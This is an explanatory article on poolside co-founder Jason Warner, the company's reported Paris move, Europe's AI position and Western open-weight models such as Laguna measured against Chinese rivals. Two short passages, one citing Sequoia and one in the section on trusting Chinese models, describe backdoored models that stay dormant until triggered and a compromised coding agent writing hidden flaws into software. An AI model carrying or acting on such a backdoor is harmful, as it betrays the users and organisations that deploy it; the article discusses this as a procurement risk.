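# Jason Warner on Western AI competitiveness, Europe and competition with China

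## Who Jason Warner is and what Warner argues

Jason Warner is an American software executive who co-founded the AI company poolside with Eiso Kant in 2023. Poolside trains its own AI models for writing software and has sold them mainly to government bodies, defence contractors and companies with strict security rules. It also argues that the West, a term it leaves undefined, needs strong AI models of its own. People often use Warner's name to mean the company, but he has said much less in public about Europe and China than about software, chips and money.

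Warner described his career in August 2024 on a Penn State podcast about the university's graduates. He learned to program at about 17, in a student job at IBM, and took a computer science degree at Penn State. After a video-streaming start-up that failed in the dot-com crash and about a year at a division of Enron, he worked at Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, and at Heroku, which hosts web applications. In 2017 he became chief technology officer of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and ran most of the business apart from finance and sales. His office incubated GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant. He then became a managing director at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures, according to a biography published by the conference organiser HumanX.

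Poolside grew out of Warner's failed attempt to buy Kant's company, source{d}, for GitHub. By 2017 source{d} had software that completed code with a neural network. Kant refused to sell, but the two stayed in touch and founded poolside six years later. Kant began as chief technology officer and is now co-chief executive with Warner, according to a profile of him by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

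By June 2025 poolside had raised $626 million. Konrad (2025) reported in *'Alien Intelligence'* that its customers were in defence, finance, manufacturing, software and government, but the founders would not name them or disclose sales figures. French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview* covered the founders in 2023, after poolside reportedly decided to move its headquarters to Paris. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, agreed in August 2026 to pay $6 billion to license poolside's model-building software and hire 109 of its staff.

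### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A closed model is available only through its maker's service, where the customer sends in text and gets text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The maker may still keep the training data and code private, so many researchers refuse to call such models open source. James Landay said in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that open weights only let people run a model, and that trusting it, improving it and building the next one on top of it require it to be fully open source.

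Open weights let an organisation self-host a model, which means running it on its own hardware without sending data to an outside provider. This matters most on air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection and so cannot reach a closed model's public service.

Model size is usually given as two figures. Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026) lists 118 billion total parameters for that coding model, with 8 billion active for each token (a word or piece of a word). Roughly, the total determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active share determines how much computation each token requires. Developers train such models on a compute cluster, a large group of linked AI chips (GPUs). Some also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

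### The argument

The case for Western AI models that people associate with Warner has four steps:

1. AI models are among the most important technologies of our lifetime.
2. At the frontier, only energy, chips and the models themselves matter.
3. Few companies can afford to compete there.
4. So the West must have capable builders of its own.

Warner himself made the claims about importance, inputs and cost in the Penn State interview, but the conclusion about the West does not appear there.

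On importance he was direct. What he calls "AI layers" are "likely the most important technologies of our lifetime", and he ranked software above every other use of them, on the grounds that software runs everything else. OpenAI and Anthropic were building general-purpose AI, in his description, while poolside had picked one domain. He expected skill at software to carry over to general tasks more than the other way round. In March 2025, at a HumanX conference in Las Vegas, he put intelligence on a par with electricity as a commodity, according to EMEA Tribune's *Poolside CEO says most companies shouldn’t build foundation models*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. (A foundation model is a large general model on which other products rest.)

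*Every young worker can have an 'infinitely patient, senior' leader* (Pringle, 2025) reported that Warner thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within three years. He meant an AI that can do "the equivalent information work for a person", which is a looser standard than many people use. Someone can accept that AI matters enormously without accepting that date, but the urgency of his argument depends on it. If capable AI were decades away, a country without its own builders would have time to catch up.

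In an answer about chip shortages and power, Warner said "There's only three things that matter when it comes to frontier AI" and named energy, chips and the AI layers. He said nearly everything else would be a rounding error for the next decade. His reason was that OpenAI had shown that bigger models trained on more chips get better. He argued that every frontier company knows this and so must keep buying larger clusters to keep up with the rest, which he called a treadmill.

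The remark is too strong if taken literally, and it conflicts with Warner's own account of poolside. Later in the same interview, he said the company's main advantage was a training method, reinforcement learning from code execution feedback. The model writes code and the system tries to run it. Code that breaks a rule of the language or crashes produces an error, so the computer can mark much of the work without a person reading each answer. Open-source projects supply a huge stock of real code to start from. Warner expected this method to give poolside some advantage over rivals in the same race. Kant went further in June 2025, telling Konrad that "It only takes one breakthrough to turn the tables on everyone". The remark could still hold if "AI layers" includes methods, but then it would do little to predict who will win. The fairest reading is probably that energy and chips determine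 who can compete, and methods partly determine how those competitors rank.

Alongside his claim about cost, Warner said the funding round poolside had just closed put it among fewer than 15 companies in the world with clusters of more than 10,000 H100 or H200 chips, then Nvidia's best. He thought four or maybe five of the 15 were start-ups. He gave no source, and he was a founder describing his own company's "very elite status", so the count is an informed estimate at best. It is also dated. At a conference in 2025, Kant spoke of more than 40,000 newer Nvidia GB300 chips coming online for poolside alone.

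The story behind Poolside's name dates from when the founders were raising their first money. They discussed a deal in which one of the smaller cloud providers would pay for their computing. Warner compared it to OpenAI's arrangement with its backer and described a 49–51 per cent split. The provider's executives did not want their own AI team to overhear, so they suggested talking by the pool. The two founders were well known but had no product, and they were considering whether they would have to tie their start-up to a larger company to get chips.

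Staffing is a smaller obstacle than energy or chips. Poolside credited about 60 people in its applied research organisation with the first models it released to the public, in April 2026. A team that small fits Warner's emphasis on energy and chips.

By 2025 he had turned the point about cost into advice, saying at HumanX that nobody should build a foundation model unless they believed intelligence was the most important commodity in the world. He said a company that saw a model as nice to have and useful for raising venture capital should build a product on someone else's. Three months later, he and Kant told Konrad that the field of companies racing towards artificial general intelligence was more or less settled, and they included poolside in it.

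Warner was counting the companies that can compete, and he said nothing about where they were. The two he named as poolside's peers, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American. If only a handful of companies can compete and some of the strongest are American, then the West already has capable builders and the conclusion doesn't require anything new. A case for something new also needs the premises that existing Western companies leave a gap and that relying on the suppliers who fill it is dangerous.

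Poolside and Kant did add this in 2026. When Poolside released its first open-weight model in April, it wrote that the West needs strong open-weight models, and elsewhere it called the Western open-weight ecosystem "still early in its development". In June Kant warned that companies must not end up with a choice between three dominant model makers and Chinese ones, as Dotan (2026) reported in *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI*. He compared that situation to an electricity grid controlled by a few firms. So Kant was objecting to concentration among the leading labs as well as to China. He called the company's turn to open source its "first and only ideological decision". It was also a commercial decision, since a company that releases open-weight models gains if customers come to distrust both the dominant labs and the Chinese ones.

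### What Warner has said about the West and China

In interviews and appearances from 2024 and 2025, Warner says very little about Western AI competitiveness, Europe or China. He does not mention China, Europe or the West in the Penn State interview, which runs more than 40 minutes. He comes closest when he says that hackers working for "nation states" attack large companies, but he names no country. Chain of Thought's 2025 podcast with both founders, *First Code, Then AGI*, has chapters on training methods, privacy, computing and the future of developers, but none on geopolitics. Pringle's report of Warner's appearance in London in May 2025 is about jobs.

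Chinese models came up in *AGI* (Warner and Kant, 2025), a talk Warner gave with Kant at a developers' conference, but it was Kant who raised them. Kant told the audience that most companies doing further training on an existing model were using Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, all Chinese, which he considered the best open models available. He offered poolside's models as an alternative to build on. He did not present this as a contest between countries, and Warner did not take up the subject.

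Warner told the same audience that they would not have used poolside's product unless they worked for "a three-letter agency" or a defence contractor. He explained this choice of customers at HumanX by saying that a company going after the hardest problem in computing should also go after the hardest places to use it. "You can't do simple on one side and hard on the other", he said. He may well hold stronger views about national security, but he did not give them as his reason for the choice.

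Warner's direct statements about the West date from July 2026 and concern open-weight models. No explicit statement by him from before 2026 has been found on why the United States and Europe should lead in AI, or on China as a rival. In July 2026 poolside also released Laguna S 2.1, which was pitched as the West's answer to the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, according to The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1*.

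### What "leading" could mean

"The West must lead" can mean that the West must have the best model, that it must have a usable alternative to a rival's model, or that it must not depend on a rival's supply. A country can have one of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

If leading means having the best model, American companies led in the summer of 2026. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 held the top places worldwide. All three are closed. Poolside's models have little bearing on this, since nobody at the company claimed that Laguna was the world's strongest model.

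A usable alternative is a lower standard, and Warner's stated ambition fits it. In the 2025 talk he promised "a fifth model out there that's gonna be at that level", which other companies could build into their products. He did not say which four he had in mind, but offering a fifth choice is not the same as promising the best one. The West's position was much weaker in open-weight models. According to the Atlantic Council, the strongest of these have consistently come from Chinese labs since 2025. The best closed models were American, but a business that wanted to run the strongest available model on its own machines would usually end up with a Chinese one.

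Independence from a rival's supply is harder to judge, because downloading a model removes only some kinds of dependence. A bank in Frankfurt that self-hosts a Chinese model keeps its data to itself, and nobody in China can switch the model off, but the bank has no claim on the next version. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's view, makes this point and adds the risk of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays dormant in ordinary tests until a trigger activates it. Sequoia considers that risk tolerable for many consumer products but unacceptable for defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure. Poolside's core customers are in those sectors, so the case for a Western supplier is strongest in the market where the company started.

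Dependence can also be a problem between allies. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to use AI without relying on foreign powers, and argues that American policy is pushing allies to seek it. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to some AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had spent years planning for such a cut-off. Gomez sells an alternative to the American labs, so he has a commercial interest in warning about this risk, but the restriction did happen. An American lead over China does not solve this problem for buyers in Toronto or Paris.

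## Poolside's reported move to Paris and Europe's place in the argument

For a time, the press treated poolside as a Parisian company. Sifted's *US AI startup Poolside raises $126m seed round and relocates to France* (24 August 2023) reported that the company had raised $126 million, opened a French subsidiary and decided to move its headquarters to Paris. The article relied on unnamed sources, two of them directly involved in the fundraising, and quoted nobody from the company.

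### What Paris offered in 2023

The $126 million came in two parts. Redpoint Ventures, Warner's former employer, led a $26 million round announced in May. Xavier Niel, a French telecoms billionaire, then co-led a $100 million extension with the American venture capital firm Felicis. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, also invested, as did Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping group CMA CGM, and several French funds. Poolside had fewer than ten employees at that point, so it had little to relocate.

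Paris had plenty of AI researchers, and they cost less than researchers in California. Meta opened a lab there in 2015, and Google DeepMind followed in 2018. Sifted's *There's a war for the top 1%* (2024) gives an idea of the pay gap. In July 2023 an AI company in Paris could expect to pay a senior machine-learning engineer about €90,000. By September 2024 OpenAI was advertising some engineering jobs in San Francisco at more than $400,000. The comparison is rough because the dates and jobs differ, but those differences don't explain the whole gap. Kant also had ties to Paris, where his previous company, Athenian, was based.

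Computing and government support mattered too. Sifted reported that Poolside was already working with Scaleway, a Paris cloud provider, on the large GPU clusters it would need for training. A few months earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had announced a €500 million plan to encourage new AI companies.

Niel led the investment in poolside, owned Scaleway and had built Station F, the start-up campus where Scaleway held its AI conference that November. The French Tech Journal's *Xavier Niel's Plot To Win AI For France* put his spending at €200 million, covering a supercomputer for Scaleway, a non-profit research lab and the conference. Some of poolside's seed money would presumably have gone back to Scaleway to pay for chips. An American start-up moving to Paris was also good publicity for Niel's campaign to make France a centre of AI, which may be one reason people close to the deal described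 it as a relocation.

### What moved

Poolside has since denied that its headquarters ever left the United States. The denial dates back to at least October 2024, when the company announced a $500 million funding round and said it remained headquartered in the US and had built a team on both continents (Leprince-Ringuet, 2024, *AI startup Poolside raises $500m Series B*).

Kant was blunter in *Inside the Model Factory*, a July 2026 Latent Space podcast interview. One of the hosts said poolside had started in France and was now taking an American standpoint. Kant replied that this story had been "haunting us for quite a few years" and said, "We from day zero were an American company." He did not dispute the remark about the company's standpoint.

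The evidence favours Kant's account of where the company is legally based. Sifted's original report described poolside as US-based and mentioned a French subsidiary, which an American parent might well set up to hire people there. None of the reports from 2023 or 2024 says that the parent reincorporated in France.

Sources are less consistent about where poolside is headquartered. Scaleway, which was poolside's cloud partner and hosted a conference where both founders spoke, called it a US company that had recently relocated to Paris. In September 2024, Berthelot and Ghosh (2024), in *AI startup Poolside nears $3 billion valuation before ever releasing product*, still called it "Paris-based". They dated the relocation to 2023, citing "reports". Any account that puts the move in 2024 is a year late. The World Economic Forum's website entry, *poolside*, lists the headquarters as the USA but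 then says the company is based in Paris.

The strongest evidence that poolside is a European company is where its staff are based. Margarida Garcia, then its vice-president of operations, said in Sifted's *We have to build a very strong revenue engine* (2024) that about 80 per cent of the team was in Europe and that everyone met in Paris each month. The company had 62 employees, so roughly 50 were in Europe. Nearly all of them must have joined after the reported move, which means poolside's European presence came more from hiring than from relocation.

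Kant explained this as a hiring strategy. The founders expected a talent war in the San Francisco Bay Area and decided early to hire no researchers there. They looked in Seattle, Serbia, Taiwan and Singapore, among other places, and made the company fully remote, with offices in Paris, London and elsewhere. Garcia gave the slightly different reason that poolside could attract more senior people in Europe. Neither mentioned the low pay that Sifted had cited in 2023, though avoiding a talent war also helps a company avoid high salaries.

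The strategy had drawbacks. Kant said poolside lacked information that circulated freely in the Bay Area, because its founders had not come from an existing AI lab. He recalled that the company, when it had about five people, spent three weeks on a single fault in its optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts the model's parameters. He thinks working such things out from scratch slowed the company at first but made it faster later. By 2026 poolside also had some staff in Silicon Valley.

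Besides using Scaleway for its computing, Poolside had by September 2024 signed several deals for Nvidia chips with Iris Energy, an Australian data centre company, as Berthelot and Ghosh reported.

Paris gained a subsidiary, an office, a monthly gathering and a share of a European workforce. The founders may have decided to move the headquarters and later dropped the plan, or the sources may have used "headquarters" loosely for the place where the research team would meet. Kant's account fits the second explanation better, but he gave it three years later, when poolside was marketing itself as an American alternative to Chinese labs.

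### Warner on European talent, capital, ambition and regulation

There is almost no public record of Warner's views on any of these subjects. The most likely occasion for him to discuss them was Scaleway's conference on 17 November 2023, where he and Kant were featured speakers. French Tech Journal summarised their talk as a vision of how AI would change software development and later other industries. *The Best quotes from ai-PULSE 2023*, Scaleway's round-up of the event, quotes Kant on training data but does not quote Warner.

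An AFP report on the 2024 VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, carried by Malay Mail, profiles the founders of Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Hugging Face, which it presents as Europe's three most prominent AI firms, but does not mention poolside. When poolside announced its $500 million round that October, Warner was quoted on AI surpassing people at software development.

So the familiar arguments about Europe have to come from other people, and poolside can only serve as a test case for them. Most of them came up at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which Walt (2025) covered for Fortune in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*.

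Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the Paris start-up PRISM Eval, said Europeans were good at research but were "lacking the capitalistic firepower". Poolside's funding roughly fits this. French investors were prominent in its seed round, but Bain Capital Ventures led the next round, which was four times as large. The other named backers in that round were DST Global, Nvidia and the investment arms of HSBC, LG and eBay. Thomas Wolf, a French co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to share, told AFP in 2024 that his company was American because raising large sums in Paris used to be very hard. He thought this was changing and that a founder could by then raise $200 million there.

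Ambition is harder to test. At a breakfast during the summit, American and French entrepreneurs and financiers said European founders seemed to lack Silicon Valley's all-consuming drive. Wolf told an audience at Station F to think of themselves as building a global company, not a French one. Poolside did much as he advised, but its founders came from outside France and had already built careers, so its example is weak evidence about French culture.

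Investors and executives also complained to Walt about the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, and about financial rules that differ across 27 countries. Some thought the laws actually limited growth, while others thought they mainly made founders believe so. Poolside's case isn't evidence for either view, because nobody at the company has publicly cited European regulation as a reason to come, stay or leave.

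### Whether the United States and Europe are one side

Poolside's language about the West assumes that American and European interests are largely the same. In July 2026 Warner said "The West needs open-weight models it can trust, run, and build on", and he presented poolside's latest model as meeting that need, according to AI Magazine's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the West’s most capable open-weight model*. To accept this argument, a French ministry would have to regard an American company's model as coming from its own side.

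Many of the people who welcomed poolside to Paris would not have accepted that. Scaleway saw dependence on American companies as the problem to solve. It presented its 2023 conference, where Warner and Kant spoke, as the start of a European response to American and Chinese dominance, treating the two countries alike. Its chief executive, Damien Lucas, said customers complained of having only American services to choose from. He dismissed S3NS, a cloud service from the French defence group Thales, as "essentially rebranded Google".

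Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, has argued for European technology on similar grounds. At VivaTech in 2024 he warned that if American firms supplied the AI tools journalists use, they could end up "setting the editorial tone of the entire world". He wanted to prevent this by building technology in Europe and selling it everywhere. By 2026 Mistral was applying the idea to computing as well as models, and The French Tech Journal reported that it planned data centres across Europe able to draw a total of one gigawatt of electricity by 2030. The chip-equipment maker ASML, CMA CGM, Capgemini, Amadeus and the French public fund Caisse des Dépôts had made multi-year commitments. Customers would also get more control over where their models run.

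Mistral was also opening its platform to other companies' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A European customer could run a Chinese model through a European provider, which would be a loss for the West under Poolside's argument. Mistral evidently thinks it can offer the model and still sell independence, which suggests it cares more about who controls the service than about where the model was trained.

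Official positions have not settled the matter. At the 2025 summit the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that European regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it is taking off". France's digital minister, Clara Chappaz, told founders that the technology could not stay in the hands of a few countries. *Europe’s AI wake-up call* (Nolan, 2026) reported that fears about sovereignty were among the main themes at VivaTech in June 2026. Digital Watch's *AI, sovereignty and infrastructure dominate the opening day of VivaTech 2026* reported that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, set out plans there to expand chip production as part of a wider effort to reduce strategic dependencies. The American restrictions on foreign access to AI models came the same month and gave Europeans another reason to worry about American suppliers.

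The disagreement is about whether Europe should worry more that Chinese labs will build the models everyone runs, or that a foreign government or company could cut off its access. An American model addresses the first danger nearly as well as a French one, but dependence on an American supplier is part of the second. Open weights reduce the second danger without removing it.

Kant's position is looser than the company's slogan. He told Latent Space that "companies, countries, people" should be able to choose the provider they trust most. On that principle, a European government could reasonably choose Mistral over poolside.

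Investment ties also make it harder to separate the European, American and Chinese sides. Niel, who helped lead poolside's seed round, has also backed Mistral and sat on the five-member board of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Fortune. Mistral has American investors too. Tech.eu's *Developing the best generative AI models* lists the venture firm a16z and BlackRock alongside ASML and BNP Paribas in Mistral's €3 billion round of September 2026.

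### Europe's capacity in 2026

That round brought Mistral's total fundraising to €6.5 billion, so Europe could by then support at least one well-funded developer of large models. The French Tech Journal's *Scaleway CEO Damien Lucas* reported Lucas's stronger claim that Europe had lost the cloud race by a decade but was only a year behind in AI, and that its main problem was now the speed of its response. He sells European cloud services, so he benefits if customers believe the gap can be closed. A one-year gap would also mean different things for models, chips and data centres.

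The French government was also counting on private money for much of the €109 billion that Macron announced for AI in France at the 2025 summit. Walt noted that the country was struggling with record government debt.

### An American company with a Paris office

There is a good case that companies like poolside strengthen Europe. Foreign labs have done so in Paris before, when their researchers left to found or join start-ups there. Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and the original founding team of H, another Paris start-up, included four former DeepMind researchers. Sifted looked at 50 researchers and engineers who had joined Mistral within a year and found that 14 came from Meta, Google or DeepMind. Poolside, which trained large models from scratch, brought more such jobs to Europe. Kant says he wants capable researchers to leave their labs and compete with him. French investors,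 including a public bank, also bought a stake in poolside.

The case against Paris starts with hiring. Delphine Groll, co-founder of the Paris healthcare company Nabla, named poolside among the start-ups whose high salaries made them rivals for her engineers, sometimes tougher ones than the big American companies. Poolside had avoided the competition for engineers in the Bay Area but still faced it in Paris. Dali Kilani of FlexAI said some of the people he recruited from large technology companies were tired of being subordinate to the United States, where all the decisions were made. Staff at a company with an American headquarters could come to feel the same way. Garcia expected the American share of poolside's workforce to grow, because people who support customers have to be near them.

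American investment in European start-ups raises the same question. In October 2026 Nvidia announced investments in four French companies, Doctolib, Entalpic, Genesis AI and Pigment, and a $250 million donation of computing to the UK (Tech.eu, *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation*, 2026). Butcher (*Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia*, 2026) pointed out that the investments all fitted Nvidia's own strategy. The companies get money and a powerful partner, but Nvidia chooses what to support.

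The answer for poolside depends on whether Europe wants skills or control. Poolside probably added to the number of people in Europe who know how to train a large model, but it did much less for European control, since the parent company stayed American and Nvidia, another American company, agreed in August 2026 to hire 109 of poolside's staff. How much of the skill stays in Europe depends on where those people live and whether some eventually leave to start companies there, as Mistral's founders did.

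## Open-weight models as an answer to China

Warner made his clearest statement about the West in the 21 July 2026 press release for Laguna S 2.1, which AI Magazine carried. He said the West needs open-weight models it can "trust, run, and build on", and added that companies and governments could use Laguna S 2.1 immediately on their own hardware. His quoted words do not mention China, but poolside made the comparison with China elsewhere in the release.

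The company argued that developers had spent the past year moving to models they could download, and that most of the leading ones came from Chinese labs. Meanwhile, several American labs had put their strongest models behind closed services and government-controlled releases. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, gave examples on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He said that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline, and that about two weeks later OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 to customers the government had approved. A ministry or bank could not self-host either company's best model.

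The claim about Chinese dominance also holds up. Lambert's (2026) guest lecture at Harvard, *Open Language Models*, included a timeline of the most important open-weight models. Most of the early entries are from Meta and Mistral. Nine of the ten models from January 2025 onwards are Chinese, and the exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025).

Poolside was exaggerating when it added that the West had no competitive open-weight option. Nvidia had already released Nemotron 3 Ultra. According to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, it was then the highest-scoring American open-weight model on a broad index of ability, though it performed below the top tier.

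### The Laguna releases

Poolside launched two models on 28 April 2026, the small Laguna XS.2 and the larger M.1. It released XS.2's weights straight away and M.1's in June. An improved small model, XS 2.1, followed on 2 July, and S 2.1 came out less than three weeks later. Poolside had started training S 2.1 on 22 May, using 4,096 Nvidia H200 chips, according to *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1* in Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's newsletter that is friendly to the company.

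The models improved quickly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests whether a model can carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer, M.1 scored 44.9%, while S 2.1 scored 70.2% with about half as many parameters. In July Kant told Latent Space that a much larger medium-sized model had just begun a 39-day training run.

Poolside did not originally plan to publish its models. Kant said that he and Warner returned to the subject of open source only at the beginning of 2026, when they saw a handful of companies coming to control the technology. He admitted that the decision was easy because poolside was not at the frontier. If it had been, he said, "I don't think we could have changed our mind", because too much capital and expectation would have been involved. This is a problem for Warner's argument, because if companies stop publishing their models once they catch up with the leaders,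 the West's open-weight models will tend to stay behind its closed ones.

### How Laguna compared in July

The table gives Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores from Poolside's blog. The memory column gives the space needed to hold each model's parameters at 4 bits per parameter.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Total parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | China | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 88.3% |
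| Tencent Hy3 | China | 295 billion | 148 GB | 71.7% |
| Laguna S 2.1 | US | 118 billion | 59 GB | 70.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | China | 428 billion | 214 GB | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max | China | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 64.0% |
| Inkling | US | 975 billion | 488 GB | 63.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 550 billion | 275 GB | 56.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 120 billion | 60 GB | 38.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 119 billion | 60 GB | 21.4% |

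Poolside called Laguna "the West's most capable open-weight model", and these scores support that claim for coding agents. Laguna beat Inkling, a model eight times its size from the American start-up Thinking Machines, but not the best Chinese models. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, scored 18 points higher than Laguna and was within a point of the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The press release's table leaves out Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already launched. Moonshot seems to have released K3's weights only six days after Laguna came out, but that was no reason to omit K3, because the table includes two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Readers of the press release alone would have thought Laguna was within a few points of the best Chinese model, and they would have underestimated its distance from the closed leaders. The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna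 S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* puts that distance at roughly 10 to 15 points, which fits the press release, but it is almost 19 points on the blog's fuller list.

Poolside also wrote that no Western lab had released an open-weight model of this size since gpt-oss, 11 months earlier. But its own blog lists two newer ones, Nemotron 3 Super and Mistral Small 4. Laguna scored far higher than both, so it was still an advance in its size class.

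The ranking depends on the test. Laguna beat Hy3 on two other coding benchmarks, SWE-Bench Multilingual (78.5% to 75.8%) and SWE-Bench Pro (59.4% to 57.9%). On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks that are hard to solve partially, Laguna scored 40.4%, behind Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 44% and Kimi K3 at 69%.

All of Laguna's scores come from tests poolside ran in its own harness, the software that lets a model use tools. For rivals, poolside generously used the highest score reported by the developer, the benchmark's creators or an independent tracker. It also published the full record of each attempt so outsiders can check the work. Customers might still see weaker results. Air Street Press reported that in other harnesses Laguna sometimes calls tools in the format it learned in training and has to correct itself. The 70.2% score also requires the model's slower "thinking" mode. Without it, the score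 is 60.4%, below Inkling's.

### What "run" means in practice

Different tokens need different parameters, so the computer has to hold all 118 billion of Laguna's in memory. Developers often compress a model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with some loss of accuracy. Since 8 bits make a byte, the sums are:

- Laguna S 2.1: 118 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 59 billion bytes, or 59 GB
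- Kimi K3: 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 GB

Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, has 128 GB of memory. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, Laguna fits with about 69 GB left for the text it is processing and for other software. Kimi K3 would need 11 of these machines for its parameters alone. At 16 bits per parameter, Laguna would need 236 GB and would not fit, so poolside's claim that it runs on a single desktop depends on compression.

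This is probably Laguna's best selling point. A small defence contractor with no outside connection could run it on a machine under a desk. But a large bank can afford a server big enough for Kimi K3, and the extra 18 points may well be worth the cost of the hardware.

### The comparison in December

Laguna did not keep its title for long. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released Beam in October, and Mistral released Large 4 the same month. Thinking Machines followed with Inkling 2 Small in November, and on 1 December Amazon (2026) released Ergo with a table comparing it to most of its rivals. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

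| Model | AI SWE (Amazon's private test) | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open) | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 29.3 |
| Ergo (US, open) | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 31.5 |
| GLM 5.3 (China, open) | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US, open) | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 25.9 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France, open) | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 15.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (US, closed) | 78.7 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 69.9 |

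Amazon left Laguna out. Laguna scored 40.4% on DeepSWE in July, which would put it behind all of these models and slightly behind Beam, which scored 42%, although the harnesses may differ.

Western open-weight models had come closer to China's but had not overtaken them. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's table. Ergo led on the ninth and on all three of Amazon's private tests. Amazon keeps the private tests out of Ergo's training data, but it also chose them, so the public results are better evidence. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) cited an independent index with a similar ranking, which put Ergo at about 38 and K3.1 Pro in the low 40s. He said no American open-weight model had been as good "in a while".

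Ergo is too large to replace Laguna on a desktop. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model built for “real-world work”* (Paul, 2026), so it needs about 550 GB at 4 bits. Its licence is also more restrictive than Laguna's. Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, described it as a revenue-sharing licence with an acceptable-use policy. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to the model and makes more than $20 million from it. Poolside released Laguna under OpenMDW, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model without such conditions. For a company that wants to "build on" a model, in Warner's phrase, that could matter more than several points on a benchmark. The Chinese company Tencent released Hy3 under the equally permissive Apache 2.0 licence, however, so such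 terms are not unique to Western models.

### Whether buyers can trust a Chinese model

Self-hosting Kimi keeps a company's data away from Moonshot, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Kant said all developers introduce biases into their models, sometimes by accident. Graylin said Chinese regulators also check models before release, including for their political messaging, and had checked more than 700 so far. Any effects of those checks on a model remain in downloaded copies.

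It would also keep any backdoor. A compromised model on an air-gapped network could not easily send secrets out, but a coding agent could still write a hidden flaw into software that people later use elsewhere. Poolside's press release gave no evidence that any Chinese model has a backdoor. Open weights alone do not prove that a Western model has none, either. Nvidia published Nemotron 3 Ultra's training data as well as its weights, so outsiders can examine it more thoroughly than most models, but it scored well below Laguna. A defence ministry's trust may depend more on the law, since an American supplier is subject to courts and security checks that a Chinese one is not.

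Many American users are not worried. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched to Kimi K3 for many daily tasks within days of its launch, according to Fortune's *Meet the American techies who don't care* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was moving to Chinese models to cut costs. The gross margin of Harvey, an American company that sells AI to lawyers, had fallen from about 50% to minus 50% by June because of model costs. It turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, according to Constantin's *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (2026).

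Poolside would have to win over customers like these on price and quality, and it started far behind. Poolside says Laguna S 2.1 processed 450 billion tokens in its first week. Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion in one week of November on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) in People's Daily, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than 250 times as many tokens, though the two figures come from different months and cover different services. OpenRouter sends requests to models on other companies' servers, so most of those users get none of the protection that self-hosting offers.

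### Distillation and the threat of restrictions

The day after Laguna's release, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable. The alleged method is distillation, and Anthropic has made similar accusations against Chinese start-ups. The Chinese government calls the accusations "groundless". Fortune noted that the methods the administration described were not necessarily illegal. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, asked whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials", according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026). He also warned of more sanctions.

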